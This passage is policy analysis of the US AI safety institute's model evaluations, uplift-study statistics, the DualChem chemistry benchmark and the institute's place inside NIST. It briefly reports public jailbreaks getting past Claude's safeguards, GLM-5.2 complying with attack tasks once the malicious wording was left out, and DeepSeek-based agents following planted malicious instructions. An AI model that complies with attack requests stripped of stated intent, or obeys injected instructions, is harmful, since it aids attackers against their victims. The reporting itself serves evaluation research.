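The British scores were less stable. The upgraded Claude solved 36 percent of the apprentice-level tasks in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published a month before the o1 report, and 46 percent in the o1 report. Both suites had 47 tasks, 15 public and 32 private, so they were probably the same. Changes to the software that let the model use tools may explain the rise, and the institutes warn that their error bars leave out this source of variation. The o1 report also contains a misprint about o1's own score on these tasks, which is 46 percent in the opening summary, level with the best comparison model, but 36 percent in the results section.

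In other respects the institutes followed most of the practices that NIST recommended in 2026. They used a separate set of development tasks to fix problems with their prompts and tools. They described the tools and the limit on messages. Experts from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the hacking attempts. The American testers explained that they were estimating performance on new puzzles of the same kind, which NIST would call generalized accuracy 14 months later.

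Most of the limits the testers listed would make o1 look weaker than it was, so its scores are best read as a lower bound. The testers had little time, and the early version they received had trouble using tools. They tried only one simple agent design in the hacking tests and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The British suite had only two expert-level tasks.

These results do not establish a model's misuse risk. US AISI and UK AISI warn readers not to treat them as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release, and note that judging the size and probability of a risk requires other information. Comparing o1 with models already on the market shows how much ability it added, which is one part of a marginal risk estimate. The o1 report includes no test of safeguards, and the version tested lacked some of those planned for release. In the Claude test, US AISI got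 past the built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly available *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. It cautioned that companies have other ways of preventing misuse, so this result could not determine the model's risk either.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published a month later on 17 July, covers the model's general abilities, cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards.

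The table shows some of the scores, in percent with one standard error. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser engine | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not available | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive: 285 hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
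| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond: difficult science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

The models score about the same on science questions, where scores are already near the maximum, but differ widely on long computer tasks. CAISI combined the results of 15 benchmarks using the simple model of ability and difficulty described earlier. On the resulting scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, then four months old.

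Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench is private, so no developer could have trained on its tasks.

#### Whether the numbers hold up

CAISI took care to treat GLM-5.2 fairly. It used the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also used Z.ai's prompt for mathematics, since scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. For the ability tests, it switched off the filters around the American models, so refusals were less likely to lower their scores. These choices follow NIST's advice on choosing a protocol that fits the purpose of the test.

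The weak point is the uncertainty on ExploitBench. The benchmark has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model gets a vulnerable version and the official repair, and earns up to 16 "flags" for progress, from causing a crash to running any code it likes. For a score of 21.4 percent, a standard error of 0.9 points is about what one would expect from 2,000 independent trials:

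$$\sqrt{\frac{0.214 \times 0.786}{2000}} \approx 0.009$$

CAISI apparently counted each flag separately, probably over several runs. But flags for the same flaw are not independent, because a model that can run its own code has usually already earned the easier flags. If average scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across flaws (an invented figure), the standard error for building attacks in general would be $25/\sqrt{41}$, or about 4 points. Opus 4.8 would still be clearly ahead, so the main conclusion would hold, though a conclusion based on a closer comparison might not.

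A later score gives another reason to distrust the small error. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days after the GLM-5.2 results, scores GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on the same benchmark. That differs from the earlier score by nearly three times the standard error, and the institutes do not explain why. CAISI also doesn't specify whether its errors describe benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, although NIST had published its report on that distinction five months earlier.

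#### Safeguards that a user can remove

CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks that contained no malicious wording, so someone who wants help with an attack can avoid a refusal by leaving out the reason. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so wrong answers counted the same as correct ones.

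These tests show only how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting it. CAISI did not test a version of the model with refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound.

GLM-5.2 also shows why models with similar ability can pose different misuse risks. Its cyber ability was about the same as that of Opus 4.6, which had been available for four months. AI 800-1's baseline includes existing models, so GLM-5.2's marginal risk might look close to zero. But Anthropic can watch for suspicious activity and close an account, while nobody can do that to a copy of GLM-5.2 on a criminal's own computer. CAISI reports both the ability and the weak safeguards, but it does not combine them into a threat profile or estimate how many attacks might follow, so its assessment, like the o1 report, does not measure misuse risk.

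### Trade policy or security

Since the start of 2025, every model evaluation in NIST's list of the institute's news has concerned a Chinese model. There is some reason to suspect that these reports serve trade policy. When CAISI published the first, an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American exports, and the Action Plan had directed the institute to study Chinese models.

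Several of the tests in that evaluation could matter to a buyer but had little to do with misuse risks such as cyberattacks. CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. It also counted downloads and measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

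In Congress, the security and commercial arguments have since merged. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. The committee titles its first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative".

The same 2025 evaluation also found security problems. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Under a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A company choosing software to handle its email would want to know this regardless of where the model came from.

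People outside the American government have found similar reasons to worry. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain. Irregular, a security research firm, later tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Britain has much less reason than the United States to promote American software, and its AISI also chose to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks.

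The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the clearest security purpose, because defenders can use its results to judge what attackers will soon be able to do. The institutes published it on 23 July 2026, four days before the planned release of the weights, and tested only cyber abilities. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

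#### What the tests and baselines suggest

The institute's 2026 reports suggest that it is not choosing tests to make Chinese models look bad. CAISI (2026) compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per unit of text. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI dropped the cost comparison and the political claims, and reported that no public hijacking attack had worked on the model. It still included Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value, which don't help in judging safety.

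CAISI also says that it committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. This matters because the model looked about eight months behind the leading American models on CAISI's benchmarks, but about two months behind on the ones DeepSeek had chosen. Publishing the list in advance would let outsiders check that CAISI hadn't changed it.

The baselines are harder to defend. An eight-month lag behind the best American model is a natural way to describe a race between countries, but it is of little use for assessing misuse risk. Someone assessing that risk would compare a new open-weight model with the best one already available to download, as the Kimi K3 assessment does with GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 assessment also makes some comparisons of this kind, but its headline chart compares American and Chinese models over time.

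CAISI's choice of models also makes it hard to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open-weight. The 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but the main results table for GLM-5.2 has three closed American models and no open one. In that evaluation's safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters, while GLM-5.2 had none, as it would for someone running it at home. This realistically compares what people can get, but it does not show that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. Testing an American open-weight model in the same way would help to show whether they do, and the institute could download one without needing permission.

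## Measuring uplift: the chemistry benchmark and the draft of November 2026

The institute's reports on individual models mostly describe what the software can do on its own. Misuse usually involves a person, so it also matters how much better that person does with the model than without it. This difference is called uplift. The institute contributed to two publications on uplift in late 2026. On 28 October, Scale AI, a San Francisco company that builds tests for AI systems, released a chemistry benchmark under a research agreement with the institute. On 24 November, NIST released its draft on evaluating uplift.

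### How an uplift study works

A human uplift study uses a "status quo", such as the internet, as its point of comparison, according to NAAIMES (2026), the International Network whose advice builds on AI 800-2.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a stand-in task. Nobody can safely attempt the real one, so the company picks a harmless compound that takes similar laboratory skills to make.
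2. Recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat profile, in this case 100 adults with no training in chemistry.
3. Assign them at random to two groups of 50. Both groups get the same laboratory, the same time and the internet, and one group also gets the model.
4. Have chemists test each person's product without knowing which group the person was in.
5. Compare the share of people who succeeded in each group.

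Random assignment makes the comparison fairer. If people could choose their group, the most motivated might all choose the model, and the company would mistake their motivation for the model's help. Random assignment spreads motivation, manual skill and prior knowledge of chemistry across both groups. But there is no placebo for a chatbot, so participants know which group they are in. Those without the model may try less hard, which would exaggerate the uplift.

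Other fields have run experiments like this for much longer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* draws 33 guidelines from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. One practice worth borrowing from medicine is naming the main outcome before the study starts. A laboratory study can record dozens of outcomes. If the model has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A developer hoping for a reassuring result may instead be tempted to emphasize the outcome that barely changed.

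### What 50 people in each group can show

Suppose 10 of the 50 people without the model succeed, and 20 of the 50 with it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{50} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.089$$

or about 9 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 2 to 38 points. The model could be almost useless, or it could nearly quadruple a novice's chance of success.

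The company therefore has some evidence that the model helps but very little about how much. Even the evidence that it helps is fragile, because the interval would have included zero (about −2 to 34 points) if one more person had succeeded without the model and one fewer with it.

More participants would help, but slowly. The table assumes that the success rates stay at 20 and 40 percent.

| People in each group | 95 percent interval for the uplift | How many times likelier success is with the model |
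|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 to 38 points | 1.04 to 3.8 |
| 200 | 11 to 29 points | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| 800 | 16 to 24 points | 1.7 to 2.4 |

Quadrupling the number of people only halves the width of the interval. Laboratory time is expensive, so few developers are likely to reach the bottom row.

Small studies are especially a problem when the result looks reassuring. Suppose only 11 of the 50 people with the model had succeeded. The uplift would be 2 points, with an interval from about −14 to 18. The company could truthfully report no significant uplift, although the data would also fit a model that nearly doubled the success rate. If the model made no difference, the company would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 points.

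Whether a developer wants a large study depends on how it will use the result. Suppose the company has decided to accept an uplift of up to 25 points on this task. If it compares that limit with its best estimate, 20 points, the model passes, and 50 people per group were enough. If it compares the limit with the top of the interval, 38 points, the model fails. The company would then need about 615 people per group to bring the top of the interval down to 25, assuming the success rates did not change. Under the first rule, a small, noisy study may pass a dangerous model by luck. The second rule counts uncertainty against the model, which gives the company a reason to reduce it. AI 800-1 is closer to the second rule, since it recommends a larger margin of safety when a risk is less certain, but it does not state either rule explicitly.

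Uplift is harder to detect on harder tasks, because fewer people succeed. If the true chance of success is 1 percent without the model and 2 percent with it, there is a 22 percent chance that nobody in either group of 50 succeeds. The 2025 laboratory trial of 153 novices came close to this problem, with only nine people completing the main sequence of tasks. Scoring the intermediate steps recovers some information, but requires judging how much each step matters to an attacker.

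### The group without the model

An uplift study needs people who are willing to work without AI, and in some occupations they are getting harder to find. Using data from the first half of 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took about 20 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. It started a larger experiment that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they consider the new data unreliable because more developers did not want to work without AI and were declining to take part.

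This probably makes the estimated benefit too low, as Becker and colleagues expect. Suppose half of all programmers gain 30 percent from AI and the other half 10 percent, for an average of 20 percent. If everyone in the first half refuses to give up AI for the experiment, the researchers will measure 10 percent. Becker and colleagues also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which they believe changed who signed up, and they could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

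Novices in a chemistry study are less likely to refuse, since few of them need AI to make compounds. Some may cheat, though, by opening a chatbot on their phones. Others may have the model and ignore it. If a share $c$ of the first group uses a model anyway, a share $n$ of the second group does not use it, and everyone would gain equally from it, then

$$\text{measured uplift} = \text{true uplift} \times (1 - c - n)$$

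With $c$ at 20 percent and $n$ at 10 percent, a true uplift of 20 points is measured as 14. Both kinds of lapse make the model look safer than it is, so supervising the participants is worthwhile.

The meaning of "without the model" is also less obvious than it used to be, because search engines now often show an AI-written answer above their results. Under AI 800-1's baseline, the comparison group should have the best model already available. A study could reasonably compare three groups, one with the internet, one with an existing model as well, and one with the new model. If they succeeded 20, 38 and 40 percent of the time, AI would have added 20 percentage points, of which the new model contributed 2.

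Such a study would be a good way to detect the 20-point difference but would have little chance of detecting the 2-point one. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 38 and 40 percent requires about 9,300 people in each group, and no laboratory could do this for every release. Uplift studies can show that language models help with a task, but comparing one good model with the next usually requires a cheaper test of the models alone.

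### DualChem

Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, is a test of this cheaper kind and the first benchmark from the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that Scale and the institute announced in February 2025. Scale could write tests, and the government knew more about the dangers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) adds that experts from the institute and elsewhere in government helped set the benchmark's scope and decide how it classifies questions.

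The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Experts curated them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale regards earlier benchmarks as too focused on openly harmful requests, so it chose realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process can produce a useful material or a harmful one.

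Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. With 600 questions, chance in which questions were chosen can move a score by about 4 points either way, so the best models are better at this kind of question than the typical one.

Besides measuring the models' accuracy, Scale looked at whether they recognised a question as dual-use. Their judgments of severity often differed from the experts', and they answered most of the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. Sehwag told FedScoop that the second finding surprised her most.

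A model can be right to answer a flagged question, because dual-use questions have good uses by definition and a model that refused all of them would be useless to chemists. Sehwag accepts that developers have to balance safeguards against beneficial use. The more worrying result is that Scale did not find the pattern one would expect, in which models refuse more often when the risk is high and the benefit low than in the opposite case.

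A developer's model may rate a question's danger incorrectly, or rate it correctly and answer anyway. Better training in chemistry might fix the first problem but would do little for the second, and could make it worse by improving the answers. The developer could also leave the model's behaviour alone and restrict who can ask such questions, as AI 800-1 suggests with its tiers of access.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the data is held out, so developers cannot train their models on it. He also said that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cares about, but that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale earns its money from testing and evaluation, so it has an interest in repeating the exercise. The division of labour still seems sensible for an institute with few staff, because designing hundreds of expert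 questions takes much more work than choosing the subject.

### Why a set of questions is indirect evidence

Scale's research paper is titled *DualChem: Measuring LLM Uplift and Dual-Use Risk Awareness in Chemistry*, but the scores Scale announced measure models' accuracy on a set of questions, which is at best indirect evidence of uplift. Estimating uplift from a score would also require knowing how well a novice does without the model and how much of the model's ability the novice can use.

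The size of the uplift also depends on how it is defined. FedScoop describes uplift as the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows, while the baseline in the NAAIMES definition also includes the tools the person already has. If a novice could answer 5 percent of a set of questions from memory, 40 percent with a search engine and 50 percent with a model, the uplift would be 45 points by the first definition and 10 by the second. The second is more useful for assessing misuse, since an attacker can use a search engine too.

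Accuracy on separate questions can mislead in either direction when the real task has several steps. If a novice needs correct advice on five independent steps, a model that is right half the time gets all five right only 3 percent of the time. A model that is right 67 percent of the time gets all five right 14 percent of the time, so a 17-point lead on the benchmark becomes a fourfold lead on the whole task. But an attacker who already knows four of the steps needs help with only one, and someone who can recognise a bad answer can ask again. Nobody can tell which case applies from the benchmark score alone.

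Developers have found the same limit in older tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of chemistry. It cautions that differences in score do not directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemicals. In the scoring method it describes, evaluators count whichever of the four answers the model rates most probable as its choice. The model never writes a reply, so it cannot refuse. DualChem improves on this because Scale also examined whether the models would answer.

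*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends that tests of dangerous capabilities identify the harmful outcome, the attacker and what the attacker already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. It compares this approach to marginal risk in AI 800-1, which suggests that people still consult the unfinished guideline. A high score on DualChem could suggest that a model might remove a bottleneck in, for example, planning a synthesis, but it would not establish that difficulty with planning had been stopping anyone.

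Biology has the same gap. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, admires much of the work he reviews. Benchmarks are still worth running despite the gap, because they are quick and can cover 30 models at once.

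Scale AI also took part in a more direct study, in which Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. According to Scale, the comparison group had only internet search, and novices with models did better than trained experts on several benchmarks. This is evidence of uplift because the researchers measured people with and without models, although the tasks did not involve a laboratory.

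A similar study in chemistry could test whether DualChem scores predict uplift. Researchers might choose three models with scores of 35, 50 and 67 percent, give each to a group of novices, and have a fourth group work with the internet alone. If the groups' success on a harmless laboratory task rose with the scores, developers would have some reason to use DualChem in place of further studies. If it did not, the benchmark would still measure knowledge of chemistry, but nobody should use it to estimate uplift. Three models would be too few to establish a reliable relationship.

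### The draft of November 2026

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the initial public draft, SP 2400-801, with a 90-day comment period ending 22 February 2027. That is twice as long as NIST allowed for the first draft of AI 800-1 and a month longer than for the second.

The title mentions neither misuse nor weapons, and the same kind of experiment can measure how much a model helps someone with programming, nursing or poisoning people. Such experiments deserve their own guidance. METR's researchers had already published one when their second went wrong, and a company running its first could easily make the same mistakes without noticing.

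AI 800-1 placed uplift studies under Objective 4, measuring misuse risk. Other objectives covered choosing safeguards, preventing theft and deciding on release, and even an accurate estimate of uplift does not settle those decisions.

Suppose the company in the example repeats its study with 800 people in each group and gets the same success rates. It would then know that the model adds 16 to 24 percentage points on the stand-in task. Whether that is acceptable depends on things the study does not measure: the other barriers to an attack, how many people would try, how much harm they would do, and how much risk the company is prepared to impose on others.

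The study is more useful for choosing safeguards if the company adds the group that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed, which uses the protected model. If 22 percent of 800 people in that group succeeded, the interval for the remaining 2 points of uplift would run from about −2 to 6 percentage points. The company could then say with some confidence that the safeguards had removed most of the uplift, at least for novices who did not know a good jailbreak.

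A skilled attacker might know one, and the study could not show how often. The company would need a red team to find that out. AI 800-1 recommends both kinds of test but leaves it to the developer to combine the results. If the developer sets its limit before measuring, as the Center for AI Policy advised, it should also write down whether it will compare that limit with the estimate or with the top of the interval.

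## How far the home inside NIST explains the institute's output

Most of what the institute has published is either measurement or voluntary guidance, and NIST was producing both long before the institute existed. The obvious explanation is that being inside NIST pushed the institute towards this work, in which case the same people would have written different documents at another agency. If that explanation is wrong, anyone who wants different work from the institute should look at its orders, budget and legal powers before moving it out of NIST.

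### Five ways NIST could have mattered

NIST's legal powers are the simplest part of the explanation. Congress told NIST to develop voluntary AI standards and gave it no authority over developers, so AI 800-1 could not have included penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which can issue binding rules, proposed the reporting requirements under Biden's executive order, while NIST wrote advice. Each agency's powers clearly affected the form of its work. But the White House presumably gave each agency a task that suited it, so it may have chosen NIST because it wanted voluntary guidance. The binding requirements fared no better, because the proposal lost its basis when the order was revoked.

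NIST's habit of drafting in public has a clearer effect. Because of a second round of comments, AI 800-1 was still a draft when the administration changed. Other NIST documents have also moved slowly, including a paper that Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, wrote for NIST on how to tell whether AI standards achieve anything. According to the 2024 version, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, NIST had approved it by that November for release as a public draft, AI 100-7. The final version, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), came out 14 months later as a contractor's report. Procedure may not have been the only cause, because the new administration arrived during those months. Lane discusses how to measure "bias" in the 2024 version and "systematic errors" in the same passage of the 2026 version, a change that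 fits the new administration's preferences.

The institute also depends on companies to hand over unreleased models voluntarily. This dependence could explain why it has published so little about the American models it tests. It is a weaker explanation for the softer wording in the second draft of AI 800-1, because the commenters had not asked for several of those changes. Any agency without power over developers would depend on them in the same way, so this pressure comes more from the law than from NIST.

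Staff culture is harder to document. The care over error bars in AI 800-3 fits an agency that certifies the fat content of peanut butter. But the institute's first head of AI safety came from outside government. NIST also has a long tradition of guidance on managing risk, including the Cybersecurity Framework, so its culture could have produced AI 800-1 as easily as AI 800-3.

Money probably affected the institute's output more than its home inside NIST did. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the institute for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That will pay for benchmarks, workshops and statistical reports, but not for many laboratory trials with hundreds of participants. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the institute "can certainly benefit from more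 resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. But nobody knows whether Congress would have given the institute more money if it were in another agency.

### Orders from outside

There are good rival explanations. Biden's executive order asked for guidelines, so any agency given the task would have written them. Congress had given no federal agency the power to license AI models or block their release. Presidents also changed the institute's priorities, which best explains what happened after January 2025.

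The institute's home inside NIST cannot by itself explain why its output changed, because it has been there the whole time. Under Biden, it drafted advice on whether to release a model and published tests of two American models. Under Trump, it has written about measurement and published tests of Chinese models. NIST may still have influenced what replaced the earlier work, because an institute surrounded by measurement scientists could easily turn to measurement once the White House lost interest in guidance about releases.

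| What happened | Home inside NIST | Presidents' orders | Limits set by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 was voluntary | Matches NIST's usual practice | Biden asked for guidelines | No agency could license models |
| It was still a draft in January 2025 | A second round of comments took time | Explain little | Little money for staff |
| Nobody finished it later | NIST may leave a draft unfinished | Trump's plan asked for other work | No law required a final version |
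| Published tests turned to Chinese models | Explains little | Trump's plan asked for studies of them | Tests of closed American models need the developer's consent |
| New guidance covered benchmarks and statistics | Matches NIST's expertise | Trump's plan asked for guidance on evaluation | A small budget favours cheap tests |

NIST's procedures are the best explanation only for why the draft was still unfinished in January 2025. The delay mattered because a final version published in late 2024 would probably still be on NIST's website as a finished guideline. Otherwise, the institute's place inside NIST mostly reinforced what presidents and Congress had already decided. It seems to have affected the form and pace of the work more than its subject.

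Britain's AI Security Institute, a rough comparison, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than to a measurement agency. It too is best known for testing models, which suggests that an institute can concentrate on measurement without NIST's influence. It also relies on developers for access to unreleased models, yet it published results for two named OpenAI models in 2026, so this reliance does not always prevent publication. But ABC News puts the American institute's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. With only two institutes and such different budgets, nobody can separate the effect of an institute's home from that of its funding.

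### The case for staying

Much of the support for housing the institute at NIST is support for the institute more than for the location. The House Science Committee, whose members come closest to defending the location itself, approved a bill that would keep the institute at NIST and have it support NIST's laboratories in developing standards. A Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would also put it there, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The location's appeal is technical credibility. An institute in the same agency as experts on uncertainty can ask them for help, and its results may carry more weight with other scientists.

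AI companies' support for the institute suggests that they trust it. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the 2024 request to Congress to make the institute permanent, and OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The institute needs this trust to test unreleased models. But developers also have obvious self-interested reasons to prefer a laboratory that cannot fine them, and a company that expects eventual binding rules may hope that a friendly agency will write the technical parts.

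MeriTalk points out that the institute survived the change of administration, though with a new name and mission. Being part of an established agency may also have helped it do so. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make its work on evaluations and standards permanent. But the organisation survived better than its projects did, and developers waiting for the final version of AI 800-1 benefited little from the continuity.

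### The case against

Obernolte is also one of the clearest critics of the institute's budget, and called even $20 million a year, twice the current amount, "insufficient". This is an argument for more money, and would count against housing the institute at NIST only if Congress were willing to give another agency more.

Lane suggests that one reason people do not adopt a standard may be that it took too long to develop while the technology changed. Her point is general, but it fits the cyber appendix of AI 800-1 well. The institute could shorten the delay without leaving NIST, for example by issuing dated editions of the guideline.

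The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned that claims about AI safety still depend on tests by the developers themselves or by evaluators they choose. NIST cannot make a developer accept a different evaluator, but neither could any other agency without a new law. Such a law could also give that power to a body inside NIST.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed something close to this. Under their bill, as Cybersecurity Dive describes it, the institute would certify outside organisations to audit AI companies, and large developers would have to hire one. The auditors would check whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, then report to the institute. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes similar requirements in the FRONTIER Act,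 proposed on 23 July, which would also require companies to report serious incidents. The institute would have a role in a compulsory system while staying in NIST, so being in NIST is not what prevents it from having one now.

The institute's exposure to the Commerce Secretary is the strongest objection, because NIST's reputation for independence did not give the institute stable leadership in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the institute's director. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served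 as the institute's acting director.

### The House bill

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give it a basis in law for the first time.

The bill would change the institute's legal position more than its character. Its duties would include reducing the risk of misuse, testing advanced models under voluntary agreements, and publishing voluntary guidelines after consulting developers. The director would have no power to regulate, and no government could use what a company shared to regulate the related activity. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST, would appoint the director. The Secretary could also choose to study whether to move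 the institute out of NIST or make it a separate agency within the department.

The bill does not require the institute to publish its tests, but it would at least let the director decide whether to publish an evaluation. The director would need a company's consent to release information the company provided. The bill sets no fixed term for directors and does not protect them from dismissal, so a director could still be fired for publishing an unwelcome result.

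The bill would not guarantee a final version of AI 800-1 either. The director would have to publish guidelines on testing advanced models and on making AI systems secure and reliable, and could add other subjects. But the bill mentions neither the draft nor the decision to release a model, so a director could meet these duties with only documents like AI 800-2 and AI 800-3.

The funding is unsettled. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate it. Obernolte offered one amendment to raise this to $100 million and another to remove a limit of 15 on specially hired technical experts. He withdrew both because the right numbers were not yet clear. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Obernolte's broader draft legislation, the Great American AI Act,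 included $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. As Kelley (2026) explained in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, that draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. This made it much more contentious than a bill about one small office.

The committee's bill seems not to have advanced since the June vote. As of mid-November, the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no later action. The bill expires when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Under the bill, the institute would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

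### The White House takes a share

While Congress considered the institute's legal status, White House officials gained influence over its work. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the institute jointly with his department, according to Reuters, citing The Information. The administration also grew more interested in testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the institute's new agreements with developers in May a sharp change from the earlier emphasis on rapid innovation.

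More interest in testing did not lead to more public results. In June administration officials reportedly told the institute to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, is about these reports. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, evidently thought Cairncross and Kratsios were the people to ask, because he addressed the letter to them although neither works for the Commerce Department.

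The institute published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause was not complete. By November the Associated Press (AP) was reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research, but new guidance kept appearing through that month. The White House therefore seems to have had more effect on the publication of test results than on guidance. That would make sense, because test results, unlike guides to running experiments, can embarrass a company or show an adversary where a model is weak.

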